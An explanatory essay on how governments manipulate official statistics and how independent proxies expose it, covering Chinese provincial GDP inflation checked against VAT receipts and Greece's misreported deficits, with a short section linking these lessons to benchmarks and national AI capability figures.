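# Manipulated official statistics, the independent proxies that check them, and what they teach about national AI capability indicators

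## What manipulation of an official statistic is, and what makes a good proxy

An official statistic is a figure that a government body compiles and publishes as the authoritative measure of something, such as how much a country produces or how much its government has overspent. Voters judge governments by growth, lenders set interest rates by debt, and some treaties attach penalties to particular numbers. The body that compiles the figure usually holds most of the raw data too, and it often answers to the government that the figure makes look good or bad. Governments have misreported figures under these conditions, most famously the output of Chinese provinces and the budget deficits of Greece, and outsiders have checked those figures against quantities that are harder to control. There are now some of the same temptations to misreport figures that compare countries' abilities in artificial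 intelligence (AI).

### How GDP, deficits and debt come about

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services produced in a place in a period. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 20, the miller sells the flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells the bread for 100, GDP rises by 100, not 170. Statisticians can reach the same 100 by adding up what buyers spend on final goods, the value each producer adds (20, 30 and 50), or what everyone involved earns.

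*Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (Callen, 2017) explains that statisticians use a price index called a deflator to turn nominal GDP into "real" GDP, so that price changes don't distort comparisons over time. Suppose nominal GDP rises from 1,000 to 1,071 while prices rise 5 percent. Dividing 1,071 by 1.05 gives 1,020, so real growth is 2 percent. If the statistical office put inflation at 3 percent instead, it would report real growth of 4 percent without changing any output data.

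Countries follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The UN Statistical Commission has adopted a 2025 edition that keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition, according to SIAP's *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026), a course outline from a UN statistical training institute. The rulebook leaves much undecided. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022), a study of how governments manipulate statistics, quotes the 2008 manual's statement that "no universal recommendation can be made" about how much attention to give each part of the framework.

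No office observes GDP directly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles it mostly from data that other bodies collected for other purposes, such as tax returns, customs documents and surveys of shops and factories. BEA's *Principal Source Data* (2019) sorts these inputs into five grades. The first is data that cover nearly everyone and fit the national accounts with only minor adjustment. The second is data with the same coverage that need heavy adjustment. The third is direct indicators, which show how a series moves but not its level, and the fourth is indirect indicators, such as measures of activity. The fifth is for cases where no data exist, and BEA extends earlier estimates using moving averages, regressions, growth factors or "judgment".

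Statistical agencies also use judgement when the data exist but look wrong. In January 2026 an unpublished price index for legal services showed an unprecedented jump that no other data supported. BEA adjusted its own consumer price index downward, guided by a different index of legal fees, and disclosed the change. The adjustment looks sensible, but it was still a judgement, and it affects the price measure used to convert spending into real growth.

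A government deficit is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue in a year, usually given as a share of GDP. Public debt is what the government owes at a point in time. The European Union's version matters most here because legal limits depend on it. *Excessive deficit procedure*, published by the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, gives these limits as 3 percent of GDP for the deficit and 60 percent for debt. Member states report their figures to Eurostat twice a year. The *Protocol on the EDP annexed to the Treaty establishing the European Community* defines "government" as central, regional and local government plus social security funds, but leaves out "commercial operations". The losses of a state railway may therefore enter the deficit or stay out of it, depending on whether the railway is classified as a commercial operation. Debt covers currency and deposits, debt securities and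 loans, so it doesn't include an unpaid invoice from a hospital supplier.

The denominator matters as well. A deficit of 3.2 billion with a GDP of 100 billion breaks the EU limit, but if statisticians revise GDP up to 107 billion, the same deficit falls just under it.

Reported deficits and debt can be checked against each other. A government that owes 600 and runs a deficit of 30 should owe about 630 a year later. If it owes 650, something other than the reported deficit added 20. The gap can have an innocent explanation, such as borrowing to buy financial assets, but Aragão and Linsi cite two studies of these gaps whose results suggest that EU members tend to under-report deficits.

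### Manipulation and its lookalikes

Manipulation means reporting a figure that differs from the one the reporter's own information and rules would give, in order to influence how others act. In the simplest case, a provincial office calculates growth of 4.1 percent but publishes 6.0 because the governor promised 6. Kenneth Prewitt's definition, which Aragão and Linsi use, is similar but refers to shaping a statistic "against the judgment of a nonpartisan and apolitical statistical agency". That definition works less well where no such agency exists and the official who wants a particular number also compiles it.

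A wrong figure doesn't by itself prove manipulation, because honest offices publish wrong figures all the time. One cause is sampling error. An office that surveys 2,000 of a country's 40,000 shops might find that sales grew 3.4 percent when a count of every shop would have given 3.0. Another random sample might have given 2.7. The office can calculate how large these errors tend to be, and they can be too high or too low. It can't do the same for GDP as a whole, which combines surveys with administrative records and estimates. BEA (2021) acknowledges that GDP's "true" value "can never be observed". The bureau therefore assesses how much its estimates change as better data arrive, and calls this reliability rather than accuracy.

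That movement is honest revision. An office might first estimate growth at 2.0 percent from monthly surveys, then cut the figure to 1.3 a year later when tax records show small firms doing badly. BEA (2026) reports that from 2000 to 2024, US quarterly growth estimates changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first estimate, 30 days after the quarter ends, and the third, at 90 days. BEA (2023) put the average change from the first estimate to the latest available one at 1.2 points, ignoring sign. So a one-point discrepancy in a quarterly growth rate is ordinary even in a country with many statisticians. The direction of revisions is better evidence of manipulation than their size. If early figures err in the government's favour year after year, ignorance is a poor explanation. Aragão and Linsi cite two studies of EU budget data in which first releases systematically understated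 the final debt figures.

Weak statistical capacity produces larger errors with less intent to deceive. A country's last census might be 25 years old. Its statisticians assume a population of 20 million, though the true number could be anywhere from 16 to 25 million, and multiply it by an income figure from a survey of the capital. They publish growth of 5 percent but would not be surprised if the true rate were 2 or 8. Aragão and Linsi describe how Morten Jerven found West African statistical offices in a similar position. This uncertainty can also hide manipulation. If the statisticians would have guessed 5 percent and a minister persuades them to publish 7, that is manipulation, even though nobody can show that 7 is false.

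Experts may also disagree about method. Suppose that the economy grows by 2.6 percent if hospital care is valued by its cost, and by 3.1 percent if it is valued by patients' survival. An office that chose cost years ago, said so, and publishes 2.6 has deceived nobody, even if critics dislike the choice. Defensible methods can give very different results. Aragão and Linsi report a calculation of one component of Denmark's foreign liabilities, the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted companies, using the various methods that international guidelines accept. The results ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP.

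The hard case is a figure calculated legitimately but chosen under political pressure. For example, a finance ministry might have three permitted methods, which put this year's deficit at 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 percent of GDP. The statisticians used the second method last year, but the minister, facing a limit of 3 percent, tells them to switch, and they publish 2.8. Aragão and Linsi still count this as manipulation, which they call "the opportunistic use of methodology space", because without the pressure the statisticians would have published 3.1.

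They seem right, even if the rules permit three methods and 2.8 is one of the three answers those methods give. The switch is manipulation because the minister chose the method for its result, and would have asked for a different one if the methods had come out in the opposite order. An outsider can rarely observe that motive, but can observe whether the office committed to a method before it had the data, and whether it published the figure under the old method beside the new one.

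A defensible adjustment to a statistic can easily turn into manipulation. After Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of its consumer price index in early 2007, the new team dropped some foods whose prices showed "abnormal" variation, which a statistician might defend. Soon, according to Aragão and Linsi, the team was excluding every price that rose more than 15 percent, which removed much of the inflation the index was supposed to measure.

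### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two often-quoted laws describe what happens to a number once something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated one in 1975, after central banks had begun to steer by the money supply. Each bank picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and the relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". His later account, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version in 1997, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader than the original, which concerned a relationship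 between two quantities.

Campbell's law, stated by the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

A statistic can be manipulated in two ways. The first is to falsify the number. American police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, sometimes did not record complaints until they had solved them. The second is to change behaviour so that the number is correct but no longer means what it did. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to questions that were going to be on it.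 The pupils did get those answers right, but their scores no longer measured how much they had learned.

Aragão and Linsi count some bent behaviour as manipulation, such as a government rearranging its payments so that a correctly calculated deficit looks smaller. The definition used here excludes this because the figure still follows from the data and the rules. The distinction matters in practice because an independent check can expose a falsified number but may well confirm one produced by bent behaviour. For example, Soviet nail factories with targets set by weight made the heaviest nails they could, and a check against steel deliveries would have shown that their reports were accurate.

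A statistic can also mislead under pressure without any misconduct. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest model as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the true quantity and *M* the measured one. Suppose true growth and measurement noise are independent and normally distributed across provinces, with equal variance. A province that reports growth two points above average will then, on average, be only one point above it, because high reports partly reflect high growth and partly reflect upward errors. If a ministry promotes the governors who report the highest growth, honest noise alone would make their actual growth fall somewhat short of what they reported, so a checker has to find a larger shortfall than that to show manipulation.

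### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of another, or to check it, because the two move together. In *Governments Manipulate Data*, the economist Frey (2021) urges the public to look at data that governments find hard to control, such as the light that satellites record at night. Being hard to control helps make a proxy good, but a proxy needs other qualities too.

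A good proxy must closely track the quantity it is used to check. Economists usually express the link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Suppose that, in years when nobody doubted a province's figures, its electricity use rose 0.8 percent for each 1 percent of economic growth. The province now reports growth of 8 percent, while its electricity use rises 2.4 percent. Dividing 2.4 by 0.8 implies growth of 3 percent, five percentage points below the official figure. That gap is strong evidence against the official figure if the method has typically missed by one point, but weak evidence if it has typically missed by four.

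The party that reports a statistic should not also hold the proxy data used to check it. Electricity figures from a utility that the governor controls are a weaker check than a foreign satellite's images. Agreement between a proxy and official GDP is also worth little if the statistical office used that proxy to estimate GDP. Counterpart data, the records that the other party to a transaction keeps, provide this independence. For example, one country's exports to another should appear among the second country's imports. These figures often fail to match even between countries with good statistics, as Aragão and Linsi point out, so an independent proxy can still be imprecise.

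A good proxy is also expensive to fake. A governor can add two points to reported growth by changing a cell in a spreadsheet, but adding the matching light or electricity use means buying lamps and burning power across a whole province, every year. Faking a proxy is much easier for anyone who knows which part of it outsiders will inspect. In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, Argentina's secretary of domestic trade, pushed the price statisticians for the addresses of the shops they surveyed. Aragão and Linsi presume he wanted to pressure those shops over their prices. The statisticians refused, and without the list Moreno would have had to hold down prices nearly everywhere.

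Last, the relationship has to stay stable over time. Suppose the province above has been closing steel mills and opening software firms, and its elasticity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. The same 2.4 percent rise in electricity use now implies growth of 8 percent, which matches the reported figure, so what looked like fraud was a change in the economy. Goodhart's law also applies to proxies, because officials who learn that a ministry or a bank tracks electricity use have a reason to manage it.

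### AI models, benchmarks and national figures

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical settings that its developer adjusted by training it on large amounts of data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, such as 500 programming problems, where the score is the share a model solves. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on those problems, much as the Texarkana contractors raised their pupils' scores, so some testers use a held-out benchmark, whose tasks they keep from developers. A national AI capability figure compares countries through their models, often the best one each has released. It may be a difference in scores or a capability lag, which is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model of equal measured ability. If one country's model scores 70 percent in January and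 another country first matches that in August, the lag is seven months. The lag might be three months on a different benchmark, so whoever chooses the tasks has some influence over the result. That may be a developer, a research group or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing unit of the US Department of Commerce.

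## Why Chinese provinces inflated their GDP, and how the inflation was measured

China publishes a GDP figure for the whole country and one for each of its 31 provinces, a term that here includes regions and cities of the same rank. Until 2018, the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) in Beijing calculated the national figure, and each province's statistical bureau calculated its own. The local bureaus were formally branches of the NBS, but *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that local governments funded them and decided their officials' promotions. Local statisticians therefore depended on the governors whose success was measured by the GDP figures they produced.

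### What officials had to gain

The central authorities appoint provincial leaders, who must therefore impress their superiors rather than voters. In 1998 the Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, told evaluators to consider "the speed, efficiency and potentials of economic development", along with tax revenue and living standards.

Each local government also sets itself an annual growth target. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that provinces set targets above the national one and cities set targets above their province's, partly to leave a margin for failure and partly to push their own subordinates. Officials also raise targets quickly in a boom and lower them slowly in a slowdown, so when China's growth began to fall after 2010, many places had targets they struggled to meet.

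Whether growth wins promotion is less clear. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) covers top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and finds that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2013) finds a similar correlation for 1993 to 2009, but it was stronger for leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians.

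Other researchers find no link between growth and promotion. In *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, Su and Tao (2024) studied provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that past work with central leaders improved their chances of promotion, but growth did not. They add that no formal rule connects an official's rating to promotion, and that the rating depends more on the opinions of colleagues and superiors than on statistics. Wiebe, quoted in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), found no correlation between growth and promotion among the leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces. Wiebe then replicated the main papers that had reported a correlation and found that their results depended on data errors or on particular modelling choices.

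The evidence for the promotion motive is therefore weaker than most accounts of Chinese statistics assume. But even if growth doesn't win promotion, officials have a reason to inflate it if they believe that a missed target will look bad, and the reported figures suggest that many do. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, subtracted each government's target from the growth it reported. With a target of 8 percent, chance alone should produce about as many reports of 7.9 as of 8.1. Provinces just met or beat their targets about four times as often as they just missed them, and prefectures about five times as often. The pattern was stronger for governors without connections to higher officials. This doesn't quite fit the promotion motive, since Jia and colleagues found that growth was less strongly associated with promotion for those leaders.

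Governments can reach their growth targets by spending more as well as by falsifying figures, so bunching above the target doesn't prove false reporting. According to Chang and colleagues, infrastructure investment rises by about 0.4 percent of GDP when a province falls one percentage point short of its target. After 2010, a one-point shortfall in a city was associated with extra local debt worth 0.76 percent of its GDP. Building a road that nobody needs still adds to GDP, so the reported figure may be correct but a worse measure of prosperity. Provincial GDP growth closely tracked retail sales growth from 2002 to 2008, but the relationship almost vanished from 2011 to 2019. False reporting or wasteful construction could have caused this change, and probably both contributed.

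Over-reporting GDP also costs a province money. In a comment printed with the paper by Chen and colleagues, the economist Wei Xiong describes a province that collects tax at a rate *t* on its true GDP, *Y*, but owes the central government a share *c* of the GDP it reports, *R*. It keeps *tY* − *cR*. With a true GDP of 1,000, a tax rate of 20 percent and a transfer rate of 10 percent, the province keeps 100 if it reports accurately and 90 if it reports 1,100. Exaggerating improves the governor's record at the province's expense, so the leaders who care most about their careers should exaggerate most. A fast-growing province that will meet its target anyway might prefer to under-report, and Xiong notes that some commentators suspect Guangdong of this.

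### Provinces that add up to more than the country

The inflation was visible because the provinces' reported GDPs added up to more than the national figure. Suppose a country's three provinces report output of 42, 35 and 28, a total of 105, while the national bureau puts the country's output at 100. Together the provinces have claimed 5 percent more than the bureau's estimate, but the total doesn't show which province exaggerated.

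In China the sum of provincial GDP was 4 to 6 percent below national GDP in the mid-1990s. It rose above the national figure in 2003, was about 6 percent higher in 2006 and then stayed about 5 percent higher. *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the gap as 5 to 6 percentage points from 2003 to 2016. Some of the gap could be innocent double counting, because two provinces may both count the same output if a company has its head office in one and its factory in the other. But double counting would not easily explain why the provincial total went from below the national figure to above it within a decade.

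Chen and colleagues also broke the gap down by sector and found that after 2003 all of it came from industry, meaning mining, manufacturing and utilities. They then broke it down by type of spending. In 2016 the provinces together reported more investment than the NBS did, by about 13 percent of GDP, and lower net exports, by about 8 percent of GDP. Consumption matched almost exactly, so investment and net exports account for the whole gap of about 5 percent of GDP.

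The net export figure is a by-product of the other exaggerations. A local bureau had to make its spending total equal its production total, but it had usually inflated investment by more than output, so it recorded the difference as goods flowing in from elsewhere. The provinces can't all be net buyers from one another, because trade between them cancels out across the whole country. That leaves only foreign trade, which customs officers record. The NBS ignored the provincial figures and used customs data.

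Investment was the easiest part of GDP to inflate because local governments reported it project by project, and nobody audited the reports or compared them with the investing firms' accounts. In 2014 Xu Xianchun, then a deputy head of the NBS, said publicly that local offices inflated these figures and that some regions turned unrealistic investment plans into performance targets for the governments below them. Consumption figures came from household surveys, and governors had less to gain from inflating them.

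### How the national bureau corrected the figures

The NBS made its own estimate of national GDP rather than adding up the provincial totals. It combined the company surveys that the provinces used with economic censuses and with records of land sales, vehicle registrations, financial transactions and foreign trade. The 5 percent gap between the sum of the provincial totals and this estimate is the amount the NBS took off.

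The NBS had good reason to be sceptical about the industrial figures. Their main source is an annual survey of state-owned firms and larger private ones. Until 2011 "larger" meant sales above 5 million yuan, and the threshold then rose to 20 million. Industrial GDP also includes small firms and the self-employed, so the surveyed firms' value added should be less than the total. In 2007 it exceeded the total. The survey stopped reporting value added after 2008, so Chen and colleagues estimated it from sales, and their estimates exceeded industrial GDP in 2012 and 2013. The NBS must have reduced the survey figures to reach its own total.

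Nobody could tell from the gap between the provincial and national figures whether the bureau had cut enough. Suppose true output is 100, the provinces report 105, and the bureau removes the excess. Some years later true output is 150, but the provinces now exaggerate by 10 percent and report 165. If the bureau still assumes an exaggeration of 5 percent, it publishes 157. Official growth over the period is then 57 percent instead of 50, and the provincial total still exceeds the national figure by about 5 percent.

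### Replacing reported output with tax receipts

To find out whether this had happened, Chen and colleagues measured industrial output using receipts from value-added tax (VAT), which governors had little reason to inflate. A firm pays VAT on roughly the value it adds. At 17 percent, the rate China charged most industrial firms until 2018, a miller who buys wheat for 20 and sells flour for 50 pays 5.1 in tax on the difference of 30. The baker who buys the flour needs the miller's invoice to deduct the tax already paid on it, which makes it hard for the miller to hide the sale. Since 2005 a computer network has let tax officials compare the two sides of each transaction.

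Inventing VAT receipts was also expensive, because before 2016 the central government took 75 percent of VAT revenue. A province that reported 100 million yuan it had not collected would have owed Beijing 75 million.

If tax rates and enforcement stay the same, VAT revenue from industry should grow at the same rate as industrial output. Until 2007 it grew faster, which fits the improvement in tax collection over those years. It then fell behind, growing about two-thirds as fast as official industrial output from 2010 to 2012 and about half as fast in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 and 2016 it shrank while official output kept growing. VAT revenue fell from 12.9 percent of industrial GDP in 2007 to 9.3 percent in 2016. The NBS was still taking about 5 percent off the provinces' total, so Chen and colleagues concluded that its correction had not grown with the exaggeration.

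Their revised estimate accepts the official level of industrial output in 2009 and lets it grow from there at the rate of VAT revenue:

adjusted industrial GDP this year = adjusted industrial GDP last year × (1 + growth of industrial VAT revenue)

If official industrial output rises from 100 to 110 while VAT revenue rises 6 percent, the adjustment lowers the output figure to 106 and subtracts 4 from national GDP. Between 2009 and 2016, industrial VAT revenue grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than official industrial output. Industry is roughly a third of the economy, so the adjustment lowers estimated GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Wholesale and retail firms also pay VAT, and adjusting their output in the same way raises the reduction to about 1.5 points.

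The rest comes from construction, which was outside the VAT system for most of the period. Chen and colleagues trust the official figures for consumption and foreign trade, so if GDP is lower, investment must be lower. Most construction output is investment, so construction must be lower as well, and that reduces GDP again. The successive reductions shrink, and together they give

adjusted GDP = official GDP − Δ / (1 − γ/θ)

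where Δ is the correction to industry and trade, γ is the share of investment that consists of construction, and θ is the amount of investment per unit of construction output. If γ/θ were one-sixth, for example, a correction of 1.5 would become 1.8.

With all three adjustments, nominal growth from 2010 to 2016 averages 9.65 percent a year, about 1.8 points below the official 11.5 percent. Using official price indexes, Chen and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated real growth by about 2 points a year, which made official real GDP about 13 percent too large by 2016. The adjustments also lower investment in 2016 from 42.7 to 35.6 percent of GDP.

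The abstract on the Brookings Institution's web page for the paper gives a slightly different figure, 1.7 points for 2008 to 2016. Going by the abstract, that calculation adjusts only industry, wholesale and retail. The published version also adjusts construction. It starts in 2010 because in January 2009 the government let firms throughout the country deduct some equipment purchases from their VAT. This lowered revenue, so a method that estimates output from revenue would have wrongly shown a slump.

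The NBS didn't correct more partly because of rank. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the paper's authors, pointed out that the party secretaries of the most important places sit on the Politburo, the small committee near the top of the party, and far outrank the head of the NBS. The bureau never published its corrected figures for individual provinces, perhaps to avoid embarrassing these officials. Xiong adds that it may also be reluctant to publish a national figure well below the central government's announced target.

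### Objections to the tax method

Most of the published criticism concerns tax policy, because a tax cut and a false output report can look alike in the data. Some tax changes were too small to matter much. From 2012, industrial firms could deduct tax on a growing range of the services they bought, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the newly covered services, excluding transport, which was already deductible, made up only 2.3 percent of industry's inputs. Exemptions for very small businesses came in 2013 and 2014, but small taxpayers' share of VAT stayed at about 4 percent.

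Exports are a bigger problem. China refunds VAT to exporters and raised these refunds during the financial crisis. Hsieh replied that the paper uses revenue before refunds, which solves that problem. But the economist David Dollar, also commenting, pointed to export zones that exempted goods from VAT altogether, so there was no revenue to refund. China widened these exemptions when the crisis hit in 2008, so exports could then recover for several years without adding to tax receipts. Hsieh answered that the exemptions took the form of refunds, so the two disagree about how the tax worked.

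A second method in the same paper helps because one version uses no tax data. Chen and colleagues estimated how each province's industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight and foreign trade from 2000 to 2007, when they think exaggeration was milder, and used those relationships to predict output in later years. (Electricity and freight were two of the indicators that Li Keqiang, later premier, watched when he ran Liaoning.) Provinces were already exaggerating somewhat before 2008, so this method should, if anything, understate the problem. The table gives average nominal growth in percent per year.

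| | 2010–11 | 2012–16 | 2010–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 18.4 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| VAT method | 15.1 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Statistical model without tax data | 18.8 | 7.7 | 10.9 |

The two methods disagree about 2010 and 2011. VAT receipts imply that official growth was 3.3 points too high, while the model implies that it was 0.4 points too low. The export exemptions Dollar pointed out should also have distorted tax receipts in those years. From 2012 the methods nearly agree, with overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. Dollar concluded that an overstatement of about 1 point a year is the robust finding. This seems the better number to rely on, because the headline figure of 1.8 depends heavily on 2010 and 2011, when the model shows no overstatement.

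Tax cuts could explain some of the remaining gap. China's tax revenue has been falling as a share of GDP for more than a decade, and Shi, in an article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, attributes part of the fall to large tax cuts under Xi Jinping. This is a reason not to extend the VAT method beyond 2016 without further adjustments, especially since the 17 percent VAT rate ended in 2018.

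Xiong pointed out that the estimated overstatement could instead be too small. Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin have all admitted to inflating their tax revenue as well as their GDP, despite the cost. If some VAT receipts were invented, the adjusted growth figures are still too high.

Eswar Prasad, an economist who has worked on China, suspected that GDP might be too low, because services now make up more than half of the economy and VAT is much harder to collect from them. Chen and colleagues had no VAT data for most services and left those at their official values. Corporate income tax receipts from those services had grown roughly in line with official output, but this is weaker evidence, since Hsieh conceded that the corporate tax data were poor and full of exemptions. He also conceded that the paper takes official price indexes as given, so it can't settle how fast the economy grew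 in real terms.

The method is better at identifying which provinces exaggerated their GDP than at measuring by how much. The VAT method's adjustments to provincial GDP have a correlation of 0.64 with those from a version of the statistical model. Both find little wrong in the big coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong, and both put the overstatement in 2015 at 5 percent of GDP or more in ten provinces, mostly in the northeast and the interior.

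### What the provinces admitted

Officials in several of those ten provinces later admitted to inflating their figures. In December 2015 the state news agency Xinhua reported admissions from Liaoning, Heilongjiang and Jilin, the three northeastern provinces, where officials said they had routinely inflated GDP, investment and household income. *China Finds False Economic Reports* (Lelyveld, 2016) reports that some counties had claimed a larger GDP than Hong Kong's. An official in Heilongjiang said investment figures had been at least 20 percent too high, an excess of nearly 100 billion yuan.

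Liaoning and Inner Mongolia revised their accounts after anti-corruption investigators arrested local leaders and accused them of overstating GDP, among other things. Liaoning's new GDP figure for 2016 was about 22 percent below its official 2015 figure, and Inner Mongolia's for 2017 was about 11 percent below its official 2016 figure. Inner Mongolia also cut the 2016 value added of its larger industrial firms by about 290 billion yuan, which accounts for its entire GDP revision for that year. In January 2018, the Binhai district of Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, reduced its 2016 GDP from about 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. Tianjin's government said this did not affect the city's total GDP.

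These confessions are a rare chance to compare a proxy with something like the truth. The VAT method had put the 2015 overstatement at about 9 percent in Liaoning and 15 percent in Inner Mongolia. It identified the right provinces, but its estimate was too low for Liaoning and too high for Inner Mongolia. Part of the gap in Liaoning may reflect a real fall in output, since the 22 percent figure compares two different years and the province's economy was in trouble.

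The confessions aren't neutral evidence either, because new leaders were admitting to what their predecessors had done, and a lower starting point made their own growth look better. One regional official told Xinhua that without the old exaggerations "the current growth figures would not show such a precipitous fall". A province that looks poorer can also ask Beijing for more money. Xiong therefore warns that officials may have overstated the amount of fabricated tax revenue.

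### Moving the calculation to Beijing

The NBS had begun to bypass local offices before most of these admissions. In 2012 it had 700,000 companies start entering their figures directly into a central online database. Local statisticians no longer handled these figures, but local governments could still pressure the companies, and Chen and colleagues cite a case of manipulation under the new system that the NBS knew about.

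The larger change came after the 2018 economic census, when the NBS began overseeing the calculation of each province's GDP, and provinces began doing the same for their cities, and cities for their counties. Xu Xianchun, by then retired from the NBS, described the change in an interview translated in Pekingnology's *Senior statistician explains China's GDP accounting*. The bureau also samples small firms and sends statisticians to audit local data, and in 2017 it set up a department to enforce the law against falsification. In September 2024 China's legislature amended the Statistics Law to strengthen supervision and increase the penalties for fabricating data.

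Xu says that provincial and national GDP should no longer differ significantly, and that is probably right. Making one office responsible for both also removes the most direct conflict of interest, because a governor's own staff no longer set the province's final growth figure. But the old discrepancy was also how outsiders knew that something was wrong, and the national and provincial figures can now match even if both are too high. The companies that supply the data and the officials who want a good figure are still in the provinces.

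The pressure on those officials may have eased a little. The median provincial growth target fell from 6 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025, while the national target stayed at around 5 percent, according to *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026). The median for 2026 is again 5 percent, and only six of the 31 provinces set a higher target.

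## How Greece misreported its budget deficits

Chinese provinces inflated figures that their own superiors would judge, whereas Greece reported its budget deficit to the EU and the other member states, which could penalise it if the deficit was too high. Greece also had less room to invent a figure, because a deficit is calculated from budget accounts with thousands of entries. Most of the misreporting consisted of leaving out expenses or counting money as revenue when it didn't qualify under the rules.

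### What a low deficit was worth

To join the euro, a country had to bring its deficit down to 3 percent of GDP. The treaty allowed debt above 60 percent of GDP if it was falling fast enough, which helped Greece, whose debt exceeded 100 percent. EU leaders approved Greek entry in June 2000, relying largely on figures for 1999, and Greece joined in January 2001.

The limit still applied after entry. If a member's deficit is too high, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, can set deadlines for reducing it and eventually impose penalties. The Council gave Greece formal notice in 2005 and again in 2010.

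The deficit also affected what lenders charged. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 February 2010 giving notice to Greece* put debt at the end of 2009 above 113 percent of GDP. It warned that lenders' new view of the risk would make new borrowing and refinancing old debt more expensive. With debt that high, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs the government more than 1 percent of GDP a year.

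### From the ministry to Eurostat

The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) describes how Greece compiled its deficit and debt figures. The General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, filled in the tables for central government. The National Statistical Service of Greece surveyed municipalities, social security funds and hospitals, and a third office supplied figures on EU grants. The statistical service sent the tables to Eurostat each spring and autumn.

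The statistical service wasn't independent of the finance ministry. The accounting office supplied much of the data, but Greece had not designated it as a statistical authority, so EU statistical law didn't bind it the way it bound the statistical service. Officials sometimes passed on figures by phone, with no document showing who had vouched for them.

The calculation of the central government's deficit starts with the state budget's balance, which is mostly in cash terms, and adjusts it to fit EU definitions. Suppose the state spends 100 and takes in 90, of which 5 came from closing an old bank account. The cash deficit is 10, but moving the government's own money isn't revenue, so the correct deficit is 15. An official who leaves out the adjustment reports a deficit of 10, which is wrong even though every cash figure in the budget is accurate. Several of the falsifications in 2009 worked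 this way.

### The 2004 revisions

A new conservative government took office in March 2004 and audited the accounts of its Socialist predecessor. Greece had just reported a 2003 deficit of 1.7 percent of GDP. It raised that figure to 2.95 percent by the end of March and 3.2 percent in May, according to an EU document carried by EU Monitor, and to 4.6 percent in September. Eurostat then reviewed the figures from 1997 onward and found that Greece had under-reported its deficit every year. The table gives the figures, in percent of GDP, from Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004).

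| Year | Deficit before revision | Deficit after revision | Part of the increase due to military equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

The misreporting involved eleven issues, and military equipment was the largest for most of the period. Under EU rules, a tank adds to the deficit when the army receives it. Money paid earlier counts as an advance to the manufacturer, which is a financial asset and leaves the deficit unchanged. If nobody reports that the tank has arrived, the payment remains an advance indefinitely. In 2002 Greek officials assured Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries. In April 2004 they said that deliveries were confidential, and that September they admitted that neither the statistical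 service nor the finance ministry had received any delivery data since 1997. Greece paid €15.3 billion for equipment from 1997 to 2003 and left €8.7 billion of it out of the deficit.

Greece similarly left some interest out of its reported deficit. From 1995 the government had an agreement with some large banks, most of which it owned, to postpone interest on its bonds and add it to the amount owed. EU rules count such interest as spending when it builds up, even if it hasn't been paid. Eurostat raised the matter repeatedly from 1996 to 1998, and Greek officials promised to comply. Greece also recorded payments to state companies, such as the railways, as share purchases, so they didn't add to the deficit.

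Other errors look more like poor statistics. The reported surplus of the social security funds was based on an old survey and was €2.8 billion too high over three years. Greece had also reported how much the funds spent on shares, but a central bank official admitted to having "no idea where such figures were coming from". For 2003, the statisticians had to estimate two months of VAT receipts and overestimated them by €1.4 billion, or 0.9 percent of GDP. An honest office could make that mistake, though it suited a government close to the deficit limit.

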